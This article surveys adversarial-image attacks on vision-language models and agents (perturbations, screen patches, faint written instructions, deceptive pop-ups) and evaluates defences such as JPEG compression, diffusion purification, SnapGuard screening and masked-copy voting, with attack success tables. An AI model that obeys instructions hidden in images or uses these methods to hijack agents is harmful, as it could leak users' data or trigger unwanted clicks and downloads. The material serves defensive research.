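# Layered Defences for Vision-Language Models Against Adversarial Images

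## How an image can steer what a vision-language model writes

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and read scanned forms. The models also run as agents. A program takes a screenshot of a web page, the model writes a command, such as a click at given coordinates, and the program carries it out. The main commercial families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, all accept images, as do openly available models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL.

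An adversarial image is one made or altered to make a model produce output the attacker wants. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too small for people to notice can make an image classifier report the wrong object. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that vision-language models inherit this weakness because the part that handles images usually comes from an earlier image model. Progress on fixing it has been slow. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *Image Hijacks* that the best classifier's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small test pictures, rose from 65.88% in October 2020 to only 70.69% in August 2023. Without a complete fix, developers can use several partial defences in sequence. Each defence is a layer with its own input, test and response, and the layers together form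 a stack.

### From pixels to words

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 numbers, which software usually scales to between 0 and 1.

The vision encoder turns those numbers into vectors. Most current encoders cut the image into a fixed grid of square patches (196 of them if each is 16 pixels wide) and produce one vector per patch, often with one more for the whole image. These vectors, called embeddings, are positioned so that inputs with similar meanings lie close together. CLIP, the best-known encoder, learned its embeddings from pictures paired with captions, so the embedding of a dog photo is close to that of the words "a dog".

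A smaller module, the connector, then projects the image vectors into the space the language model uses for words (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*). The language model processes the picture as extra word-like vectors alongside the user's question. It produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If the finished text is a command to a tool, the surrounding program executes it.

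For an image $x$ and user text $q$, the encoder computes $z = E(x)$, a fusion step combines $z$ and $q$ into $h = f(z, q)$, and the language model generates $y = g(h)$. An error in $z$ carries through to $h$ and $y$, because the language model does not go back to the pixels unless the system is designed to let it.

Two properties of this chain help the attacker. First, words printed in a picture and words typed by the user become the same kind of vector, and nothing in the basic design marks which the model should obey. Second, pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can adjust them in tiny steps in whatever direction helps, whereas a text attacker has to swap whole tokens. On one openly available model, Bailey and colleagues' best text attack forced an exact sentence 13.5% of the time, while a barely visible image change did so 99% of the time.

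### What the attacker is solving for

Let $y^*$ be the text the attacker wants and $\delta$ the change made to the image. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \log P(y^* \mid x+\delta,\ q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The attacker chooses the change that makes the target text most likely while staying small enough to fit the budget $\varepsilon$. An attacker who cannot predict the user's question adds up this quantity over many sample questions, so that one image works whatever the user types.

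The subscript $p$ specifies how to measure the size of the change, and the two most common measures are the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\delta$. Shifting all 150,528 values by 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.063 but an $\ell_2$ norm of about 24. Switching one colour value of one pixel from fully off to fully on makes both norms 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 therefore allows the first change, a faint haze over the whole picture, but not the second, a single bright dot. An $\ell_2$ budget of 2 allows the dot but not the haze. Neither norm suits an attacker who can paint anything inside a rectangle of the screen, where the natural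 limit is the rectangle's area.

### Goals and knowledge

What counts as the target text depends on the attacker's aim. The mildest aim is a wrong description: the model reports something that is not in the picture. Another is disallowed content, where the image gets the model to write what its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. The attacker may also want an action the user did not ask for, such as a click, a download or an email containing private data. Jain and colleagues sort the literature in much the same way. Of 65 studies they characterise, 20 concern the correctness of output, 21 safety rules and 14 control of behaviour. Another 11 concern tampering with training data, a separate problem that image defences at the time of use do not address. (One study falls under two headings.)

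Attackers differ in how much they know about the model, as well as in their aims. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read answers, as is usually the case with commercial models. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the weights.

Separately, attacks differ in whether they take the defence into account. An attacker prepares a fixed attack without regard to the defence under test, and designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of it. An adaptive attacker does not necessarily have white-box access. For example, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but has none of its weights.

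### Four test cases

Defences differ in which images they stop, and four cases, held fixed, bring the differences out.

In the *perturbed photo*, a snapshot of a dog with a frisbee carries a faint change spread over all its pixels, within a budget of 16/255. A person still sees the dog, but the model captions the photo as a fire hydrant. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a study of attacks on closed models, includes real responses in which GPT, Gemini and Claude models all similarly misidentified a photo of a panda as a dog.

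A *screen patch* is a small region of a web page, perhaps an advertising slot, whose pixels an attacker has optimised so that an agent reading a screenshot of the page picks the attacker's content. The rest of the page is unaltered. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes such an attack, tuned so that the agent keeps choosing the attacker's item even when the page renders differently.

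In a *written instruction* attack, the attacker writes a command into the picture in text too faint or tiny for a person to notice, but the model still reads it. This requires no optimisation. Zhang and colleagues list precedents including faint text in screenshots read by the Comet browser, low-contrast instructions in medical images, and words that appear only after software shrinks the picture.

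Another attack, the *plausible pop-up*, uses ordinary pixels. A box on the page welcomes the user back and offers a "Continue" button that leads to a malicious download or a fake sign-in form. The button's address is in the page's code and doesn't appear in a screenshot, so a defence that inspects only the image finds no evidence of the attack. The pop-up still counts as an adversarial image under the definition above, because the attacker made the visible box to produce a click.

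### Image hijacks, 2023

In work first circulated in 2023, Bailey and colleagues showed how much control a white-box attacker can get over LLaVA, which joined a CLIP encoder to the language model LLaMA-2. They trained images to make the model do one of four things: output an exact sentence directing the user to a malware site, leak the user's text inside an email command, answer harmful requests, or assert that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They tested the first two on 1,000 user instructions not used in training, and counted the malware sentence only if it matched word for word.

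The exact-sentence attack's success rate jumped from 0% with a budget of 2/255 to 94% at 4/255. At 16/255, it reached 99%, while the leak attack reached 90% and the harmful-request attack 92%, compared with 4% for an unaltered photo. False beliefs were much harder to plant, with a success rate of 10% at 16/255 and 85% only when the attacker could change the image without limit.

Patches behaved the same way. In a fixed position, a square patch 40 pixels wide never worked, but one 60 pixels wide, about 7% of the image, forced the exact sentence 95% of the time. When the patch could appear anywhere in the image, it had to be 160 pixels wide, covering half the image. This offers some reassurance in the screen-patch case, but less than it seems, because many web pages put their advertising in predictable places.

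In 2023 tests, adversarial images made for one vision-language model did not work on others. Images trained on LLaVA had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, another open model, and vice versa. An image trained against two models at once fooled both, with success rates of 99.8% and 80.6%, but failed completely on a third. At the time, it was reasonable to conclude that keeping a model's weights secret was a decent defence.

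### Attacks that reach commercial models

That conclusion no longer holds for wrong descriptions. The attacks that overturned it solve an easier problem than producing an exact target sentence. The attacker picks a second picture, such as one of a fire hydrant, and changes the dog photo until several openly available encoders give both pictures nearly the same embedding. The attack relies on a commercial model's private encoder representing images in a similar enough way.

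The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. When the output is a free-form caption, the rate depends on how researchers define reaching that goal. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the target model caption both the altered photo and the target picture. Another language model then scored the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. They also used a keyword matching rate. People label each target picture with a few words, such as "kid, eating, cake", and the rate measures how often the altered photo's caption contains at least one, more than half, or all of them.

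M-Attack, which compares random crops of the two pictures, reached 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. On the strict keyword measure, which requires all the keywords to appear in the caption, it reached only 13% on GPT-4o.

FOA-Attack followed two months later and also matches the pictures part by part. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) raised the threshold for success to 0.5, roughly the point where both captions have the same subject, and used 1,000 images, whereas the headline M-Attack figures are based on 100. At that threshold, the success rate on GPT-4o was 60.3% for M-Attack and 75.1% for FOA-Attack. Later teams have rerun both attacks on newer models. The most recent results come from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao,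 Li and colleagues, 2026), with a set at the stricter threshold from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Score needed | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 95% | not tested | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.3 | 29% | not tested | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
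| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 60.3% | 75.1% | Jia and colleagues, 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.5 | 6.0% | 11.9% | Jia and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 28.5% | 35.0% | Jia and colleagues, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 53.5% | 58.1% | Jia and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5 | 30.9% | 34.0% | Jia and colleagues, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.3 | 40% | 44% | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 40% | 45% | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
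| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 85% | 87% | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.3 | 88% | 92% | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.3 | 95% | 97% | Zhao and colleagues, 2026 |

Rows with different thresholds are not comparable, because the threshold strongly affects the success rate. When *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) required a score of 0.9, M-Attack and FOA-Attack both had success rates below 5% on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A caption that gets the hydrant right and the street wrong may pass at 0.3 and fail at 0.9. The lower threshold suits an attacker who only needs the dog to vanish from the caption, but it overstates success for one who needs a particular detail. Sample size matters too. When Zhao and colleagues went from 100 image pairs to 1,000, M-Attack's success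 rate on GPT-6 Astra fell from 40% to 28%.

Even so, newer models are not reliably harder to fool. Among rows with the same 0.3 threshold, M-Attack's success rate fell sharply on GPT models between 2025 and 2026 but rose from 29% to 85% on Claude models. The language model judging the captions also changed in that time, which could account for a few percentage points but hardly for fifty. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller increase for its own attack, from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The companies do not publish their encoders, so outsiders can only guess at the reason.

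The attacks have also improved. Zhao and colleagues' M-Attack-V2 reaches 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two more open models to its training raises the GPT-6 Astra figure to 73%. In August 2026, the newest attack from Jia and colleagues scored 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash at the 0.5 threshold.

Longer reasoning barely helps because it starts from the corrupted embeddings. M-Attack-V2 fooled OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in 98% of trials. In some of them, o3 zoomed in on the odd-looking region and called it uncertain, but still described the attacker's target.

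A tighter perturbation budget makes attacks less successful. At 4/255, M-Attack-V2 had a success rate of at most 20% on the GPT-6 models, though still 57% on Grok 4.7. But attackers have little reason to accept so tight a limit, because people often miss larger changes too. Zhao and colleagues asked people to sort altered images from clean ones, and at 16/255 they caught only 42% of the altered images, despite knowing that some were there.

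All these figures for commercial models concern captions, so they are evidence about the perturbed photo but do not show that invisible noise can make a closed model send an email. Bailey and colleagues noted that changing what a picture seems to contain is a different task from hiding instructions in it, and that only the former had transferred. An attacker who wants a commercial agent to take an action has less need of noise anyway, because the written instruction and the plausible pop-up require no access to the model's weights.

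### Where five layers can intervene

A defender can inspect something at every stage between the pixels and the executed action. Ye and colleagues group defences applied when the model is in use by whether they clean the input, adjust the model's internals or validate the output. The five layers below divide these three categories more finely and also cover the action.

A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags or blocks. The joint miss rate of a stack of layers is the share of attacks that every layer lets through. An attack that gets through may not affect the model's output, so the miss rate and the attack success rate can differ for the same images.

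| Layer | What it receives | When it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | The pixels, and any text it can read in them | Before the vision encoder | Alter the image, or reject it |
| Feature smoothing | Embeddings of several slightly varied copies of the image | Between the vision encoder and the language model | Alter the embeddings |
| Distribution check | Embeddings or other internal values, compared with those of normal inputs | After encoding, usually before the answer | Reject the input, or ask a person to review it |
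| Consistency check | The image, the question and a draft answer | After the draft, before the user or a tool receives it | Reject the answer, or ask the user to confirm |
| Action validation | The proposed action, the user's task and, where available, facts outside the screenshot such as a link's destination | After the model proposes an action, before the program executes it | Block the action, or ask the user to approve it |

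## Screening and cleaning the image before the model reads it

Input screening is the defence layer that acts before the vision encoder, and it takes two forms. Some methods slightly alter every image to try to disrupt any attack, without checking for one first. Others leave images unaltered but check them for signs of an attack and reject any that seem suspicious.

A screener that alters every image raises no false alarms, but it removes some detail from harmless images, which makes the model's answers worse. Researchers call that loss the clean cost. A screener that rejects images leaves the ones it passes unchanged, but it also blocks some harmless ones.

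### Why small alterations disturb an attack

A perturbation limited to tiny pixel changes works because thousands of them push the encoder the same way. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, found that attacks grew stronger with more rounds of optimisation and with finer adjustments in each round. Much of an attack's power therefore lies in fine detail, which a person or a model doesn't need to recognise a dog. Scrambling that detail should hurt the attacker more than the user.

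JPEG compression disrupts adversarial perturbations by rounding. It represents each small block of the image as a mix of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, so a tiny change often rounds back to the original value. Rounding explains only part of the benefit. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) predicted how much of each perturbation rounding would undo, and their prediction correlated only weakly with accuracy under attack (correlations of 0.19 on photos containing text and 0.26 on shopping pages).

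Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. If an attacker has moved nine neighbouring values up or down by 4 steps, roughly at random, their average typically moves by only about 1.3 steps. Masking blanks out random pixels, which removes part of the attacker's pattern. Cropping trims the edges and stretches what remains to the encoder's input size, which moves every pixel relative to the encoder's grid of patches.

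Chen and colleagues shifted attacked images sideways, wrapping the edge around so that no pixel value changed. In their example with LLaVA-1.5, whose patches are 14 pixels wide, a shift of 3 pixels restored the correct answer, but a shift of 14 did not. The longer shift moves whole patches without changing the pattern inside them. In newer Qwen and InternVL models, recovery also dipped at shifts of one and two patch widths. The attacker has fitted the perturbation to the inside of the patches, so a small misalignment disrupts it.

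The SmoothShift defence smooths the image and then shifts, rotates or rescales it. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, attacks of 4/255 cut accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, from 48.6% to 10.9%. SmoothShift brought it back to 42.4%, while reducing the number of brightness levels instead brought it back to only 16.3%. On unattacked photos, SmoothShift scored 45.8%, about three points lower than the model without the defence.

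### Alterations the attacker expects

Those attackers had prepared their images without accounting for the defence. Results differ when an attacker has anticipated the alteration, as Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) found with cropping in *VALD*. Their system makes ten altered copies of a suspicious image, captions each copy, and has a language model merge the captions. In one experiment, they restricted the pipeline to one kind of alteration at a time and scored the final caption by its similarity in meaning to one written by a person. LLaVA scored 0.722 on clean photos.

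M-Attack lowered that score to 0.360. With cropping alone, the pipeline scored 0.359, so cropping did not help. Blur raised the score to 0.707, JPEG compression to 0.701, and masking, which the SmoothVLM defence relies on, to 0.687.

Cropping worked about as well as blur against MF-ii, an older attack, raising the score from 0.268 to 0.716. It is weaker against M-Attack because that attack itself uses random crops, so almost any crop of the altered photo resembles the attacker's target. Ten cropped copies then produce ten captions of the wrong picture, and merging them gives a confident wrong answer. An attacker who knows which alteration a defence uses can try to make an image that survives it.

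Blur did well against an attack whose designers had not prepared for it, so the result is not a reason for defenders to switch to blur. Lin and colleagues tested how preparation affects JPEG compression as a defence, using TextVQA images. Against attacks prepared for mild to moderate compression, a heavy setting (quality 20) kept accuracy at 70.6%. When they added an attack prepared for heavy compression, accuracy fell to 58.5%. They also cite PRAC, an attack on shopping agents. Mild compression cut its success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker optimised through the compression. In these cases, preparation helped the attacker a lot but did not fully overcome the defence.

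Kadvil and colleagues' mixture of all four alterations scored 0.673 against M-Attack, worse than blur alone because some of the ten copies were useless crops. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect may reasonably accept the lower score as a hedge. Heavier blur worked better, scoring 0.707 against M-Attack at the strongest setting they tried, compared with 0.600 for light blur. It didn't reduce performance on clean photos in this experiment, but a model can still recognise "a dog with a frisbee" after a good deal of blurring that would make a street sign or a price unreadable.

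### Diffusion purification

Purification means altering an image to remove an attack while keeping the image's content. The leading method uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. DiffPure, the original version, has three steps.

First, the software adds random noise to the image:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise and $t$ runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (almost pure noise). As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks, so the picture fades and noise replaces it. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, each bringing the image closer to one that looks natural and fits what is still visible. When it reaches $t=0$, the software passes the result to the vision-language model.

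The noise masks the perturbation, and the diffusion model is unlikely to restore it because natural photographs don't contain such patterns. The amount of noise is hard to choose because the attack survives if there is too little, but too much erases small details, which the diffusion model replaces with plausible but invented ones. DiffPure uses the same amount for every image, $t=0.075$.

### DiffCAP's rule for stopping

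Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAP*, set the amount separately for each image. Their software adds a little noise, computes the image's embedding, adds a little more, and computes the embedding again. It stops at the first $t$ for which

$$\cos\big(E(x_t),\,E(x_{t-0.01})\big)\ \ge\ 0.96 ,$$

that is, when one more dose of noise barely changes what the encoder sees. Only then does the diffusion model clean the picture. The reasoning is that an attacked image sits in a precarious spot, where slight noise changes its embedding a great deal. Once the noise has dislodged it, the embedding settles.

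To set the threshold, noise was added to pairs of clean and attacked images until the two groups' similarity scores were statistically indistinguishable. The clean images' average score at that point, 0.96, became the threshold.

The results below are for LLaVA-1.5 with attacks of 4/255. Caption quality is measured by CIDEr, a score of overlap with captions written by people that can exceed 100. The VQAv2 (general questions about photos) and TextVQA rows show percentage accuracy.

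| Test | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, DiffPure | Attacked, DiffCAP | Clean, DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 3.1 | 105.0 | 116.9 | 120.4 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 1.0 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| VQAv2 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| TextVQA | 37.1 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 28.9 | 28.3 |

After purification, captioning performance recovers almost completely. The attack also no longer affects accuracy on TextVQA, but purification itself makes the model lose almost a quarter of its correct answers. DiffCAP adds about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. In a smaller test on the open model MiniGPT-4, with perturbations of up to 16/255, an adversarial image raised the number of harmful requests answered from 16 to 24 out of 40, and DiffCAP reduced it to 14.

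Fu and colleagues also offer a proof that enough noise restores the original label. It requires

$$\sigma_t\ >\ \frac{2\,\|\delta\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)} ,$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the strength of the noise relative to the picture, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $p_1$ is the chance that the model labels a noisy copy of the clean image correctly, $p_2$ is the chance of the likeliest wrong label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations. The proof is sound as far as it goes, but DiffCAP adds far less noise than it demands. Take DiffPure's noise level, which is higher than DiffCAP's usual one, and suppose the model is right 99% of the time. The inequality then holds only for changes with an $\ell_2$ norm below about 0.6. A 4/255 change to every value of a 224 by 224 image has a norm of about 6.

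*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2026), a later version of the paper, concludes that adversarial effects fade steadily as noise accumulates. The mathematics in the 2025 version supports only the narrower claim that an upper limit on the embedding's movement at each step keeps shrinking. An embedding that has stopped moving could still represent the attacker's picture, or nothing meaningful, so the case for DiffCAP rests on its test results.

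### Web pages and small text

An agent's screenshot is harder to clean than an ordinary photo because the agent's action may depend on a few words or one product picture. Most purifiers shrink the image to the diffusion model's fixed size, often 256 by 256 pixels, which makes small text unreadable.

Lin and colleagues measured how much purification lowers accuracy on clean TextVQA photos for an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. Their main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the regions the model attends to and less elsewhere. Accuracy fell by 35.7 points when it shrank the image first, but by 4.0 points when it processed the image in overlapping tiles at full resolution. DiffCAP, run on tiles in the same way, caused no measurable loss. So purification doesn't inherently cause the loss on text that Fu and colleagues found, although the two teams also used different models.

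The small loss depends on purifying each image many times, because purification is random and two cleaned copies of one image can lead to different answers. The 4.0-point figure comes from a majority vote over 20 copies. Averaging the scores of four copies raised the loss to 10.8 points. At 1.4 seconds per copy, making 20 copies one after another takes about 28 seconds, which is slow for an agent that needs a fresh screenshot after every click.

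The test of protection against attacks used shopping pages with five products, where the photo of one wrong product had been altered. The perturbation budget was 64/255, so people could see the change but would not mistake the product. The attacks were designed to survive the resizing and compression that websites apply. The strongest single type of attack made the undefended agent choose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages. With the Divide-and-Conquer purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of pages, even when each page faced the worst of eight prepared attacks. Among simple image alterations needing little computation, the best one with a similar loss of accuracy on clean pages reached 40.0%. Very heavy JPEG compression reached 68.3%, but it lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the purifier.

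With only 60 pages tested, the true rate behind the 85.0% could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 93%, but the lead over simple alterations is too large to be chance. On these pages, methods that estimated from the image where to add noise, or how much, were no more robust than adding a fixed amount everywhere, which bears on DiffCAP's central idea.

### Attackers who optimise through the purifier

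The attackers in the shopping test knew the agent's model but not the purifier. An adaptive attacker would optimise the image through the purifier, looking for a change that still works after cleaning. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes one such attack on image classifiers protected by purification. It computed gradients back through the whole denoising process and lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 20% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet.

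The same survey found no equivalent test for models that read text, alone or with images. Its catalogue contains four diffusion-based defences, and nobody had published an attack optimised through any of them. Only one of the four, CoDefend, protects a multimodal model, so the finding is more limited than it first appears. The catalogue excludes DiffCAP as a borderline case.

Fu and colleagues had already attacked DiffCAP themselves, in an appendix, using 100 images per dataset and a budget of 8/255. They approximated the gradient through the purifier and, in the strongest version, averaged it over three random runs. Taken at face value, the losses were small. LLaVA's COCO caption score fell from 122.2 on clean purified images to 114.9 under this attack, and its TextVQA accuracy fell from 25.1% to 21.7%.

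The attack may not have been as strong as it could have been. Averaging over random runs should help the attacker, yet in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the averaged attack did less damage than the version without averaging. This suggests 50 rounds and three runs were too few, or that 100 images give noisy results. Fu and colleagues also imposed a minimum amount of noise whenever the attacker's budget exceeded 4/255, but a real defender doesn't know the budget in advance.

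By November 2026 the gap had narrowed. Chen and colleagues attacked SmoothShift with knowledge of its alterations and report that it still improved on the undefended model. Lin and colleagues included an adaptive attack in their test protocol. It starts from an image that already fools the agent and optimises it through the defence for 60 rounds. They extend some runs to 180 rounds to see whether the attack is still improving, and they check that a larger budget never makes the attacker do worse, which would be a sign of a broken attack. They also cite PureProof, which attacks vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, defended by DiffPure and a similar purifier. But an adaptive test gives only an upper limit on a defence's robustness, because a better attack may be found, and the tests on multimodal purifiers are few and recent.

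### Rejecting suspicious screenshots

A screener that rejects images needs a sign that distinguishes attacks from ordinary images. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines two such signs, one from the pixels and one from the words on the page.

The pixel sign is a measure of how varied the page's edges are. At each pixel, the gradient $\nabla x$ describes how sharply brightness changes. SnapGuard computes the variance of its size over the whole screenshot:

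$$\phi(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla x\|^2\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla x\|\big]\big)^2 .$$

A busy page with photos, text and buttons has edges of every strength and scores high. Du and colleagues observed that attacked pages tend to be smoother. Two harmless examples scored around 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. The team set the threshold at 4,450 so that no more than 5% of harmless images would fall below it.

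SnapGuard runs text recognition on the original screenshot and on a copy with its near-white areas inverted. Inversion can make pale text on a white background readable, but it helps less when the text is so pale that the software inverts it too. SnapGuard then searches the recognised text from both images for four kinds of phrase: prompts to click or interact, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and commands to override earlier instructions.

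Du and colleagues compared this with asking GPT-4o whether a screenshot contained an attack. The figures are the share of images each method flagged.

| Images | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up windows | 70% | 84% |
| Instructions in normal-looking page elements (browser agents) | 82% | 89% |
| Instructions in ordinary-looking posts | 71% | 92% |
| Hidden page elements carrying commands | 80% | 80% |
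| Near-invisible pixel changes to a whole page | 53% | 0% |
| Perturbed product photos, as separate images | 75% | 4% |
| Perturbed product photos, in a screenshot | 13% | 0% |
| Harmless images containing text | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

GPT-4o matched or beat SnapGuard on attacks made of words but missed nearly all the pixel attacks. SnapGuard caught some of those and took 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o. Both of the signs SnapGuard checks for help it detect attacks. Without the gradient measure, its average detection rate fell from 66% to 49%.

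The gradient measure is nevertheless an unreliable sign of a perturbation. A faint perturbation adds fine variation to a picture, so there is no obvious reason it should make a page smoother. For perturbed product photos in a screenshot, SnapGuard flagged 13% of attacked pages and 14% of harmless ones, which is no better than chance. The measure may partly reflect differences between the kinds of page in the test set. All eight attacks also predate SnapGuard, so none of their designers was trying to evade it.

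A 14% false alarm rate is a serious obstacle for an agent. A task that takes 20 screenshots would trigger nearly three false alarms on average. If one screenshot in a thousand contained an attack and SnapGuard caught 66% of them, only about one alarm in 210 would be real. Attacks made up 70% of the test images, so any overall score looks much better than it would in use.

### Flagging an attack for the right reason

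A guard can correctly flag a dangerous page by luck. In *Beyond the Verdict* (September 2026), Lee and Choi tested whether guards can point to the text that makes a page dangerous. They used six general vision-language models as guards and did not test SnapGuard. Each model received the user's instruction along with the screenshot, whereas a pure image screener receives only the image.

The dataset contains 9,954 pairs, each with an instruction and a screenshot of a real website with added text. In 62% of the pairs, the added text was meant to divert the agent from its task. In the rest, the text was either consistent with the instruction or unrelated to it. The guard had to say whether the page contained a diversion and, if so, draw a box around it.

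Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout ranked pages by danger about equally well (0.752 and 0.751, where guessing scores 0.620). But Qwen both detected the attack and boxed roughly the right text in 42.6% of cases, compared with 4.7% for Llama and 64.0% for the best guard, GPT-5.6-luna. Someone reviewing Llama's alarms would mostly be looking at the wrong part of the page and might well dismiss a real attack.

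On harmless pages, false alarm rates ranged from 11.0% for GPT-5.6-luna to 47.7% for Gemma-3-27B. In at least 78% of their false alarms, five of the six models quoted the added text but didn't properly check it against the user's request. For the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, about 77% of false alarms concerned ordinary parts of the website.

Lee and Choi then replaced each hostile text with a harmless one in the same place and style. Among the cases each model had correctly flagged, GPT-5.6-luna dropped the alarm after the swap in 79.8% and Gemma-3-27B in only 22.9%. A guard that still raises the alarm after the swap is responding largely to how the injected notice looks. Such a guard produces false alarms on any site with eye-catching banners and gives little protection against an attacker who copies the site's own design.

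Checking the command separately can fix part of this. Lee and Choi extracted the command from the page and asked the model, in text alone, whether carrying it out would depart from the user's instruction. This raised Llama-4-Scout's acceptance of commands the user had endorsed from 29.9% to 91.2%. On the swapped screenshots, though, the same technique increased false alarms for five of the six models.

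### Verdicts on the four test cases

Cleaning works best on the perturbed photo. Kadvil and colleagues' paper includes this example. LLaVA reported a red fire hydrant when undefended and a dog with a frisbee when their defence was applied. Blur still worked at the test case's budget of 16/255, whereas DiffCAP's main results only cover budgets up to 4/255. Both will probably stop a fixed attack, but an attacker who has prepared for the particular alteration has a much better chance of succeeding. These tests used open models, so the benefit for commercial ones is an extrapolation.

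Purification at full resolution is a promising defence against the screen patch, given its 85.0% result on shopping pages. But the attacker in that test had to keep the product recognisable, whereas one who owns an advertising slot can put any image in it. Simple alterations to the image are unlikely to work because this attacker has already tuned the patch to survive differences in rendering. SnapGuard scored only 13% on the most similar attack, which is too low to help.

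Cleaning is the wrong defence against instructions written in an image, because the words are part of the picture's content. A purifier good enough to preserve a price tag will tend to preserve the attacker's sentence too, and blur strong enough to erase that sentence would also erase text the user needs. Rejecting the image works better. Screeners detect roughly 70% to 90% of instructions on web pages, although faint or tiny text is harder to read than most of those examples. The screener also has to inspect the image at the size the model receives, or it will miss words that appear only after the image is shrunk.

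Cleaning the image has no effect on a plausible pop-up, because the box is made of ordinary pixels. SnapGuard caught 70% of pop-ups and GPT-4o caught 84%, but the pop-up in this test case uses the same words as thousands of harmless pages, so a screener strict enough to block it would also block many of those pages.

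## Smoothing the model's image features

Smoothing makes a model less sensitive to small pixel changes by averaging its results over several copies of an image, each with different random noise added. A perturbation then has to work on most of the copies, not just on one exact image.

Methods differ in where they combine the results. SmoothVLM has the model answer once for each copy of the image, then takes a vote. Feature-Space Smoothing averages the embeddings, so the language model receives one steadier input and writes one answer. FARE has the same aim, but instead of averaging, it retrains the vision encoder so that small pixel changes barely move the embedding.

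### Voting over masked copies

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SmoothVLM, a defence against adversarial patches. SmoothVLM makes several copies of an image, randomly masks some of the pixels in each (5% to 20% in the tests), and gets the model's answer for every copy. A second language model judges whether each answer shows the attacker's influence, and SmoothVLM returns an answer from the larger group. The tests used 300 patched images, all of which had fooled the undefended model. With ten copies, fewer than 5% of the attacks on LLaVA-1.5 still worked.

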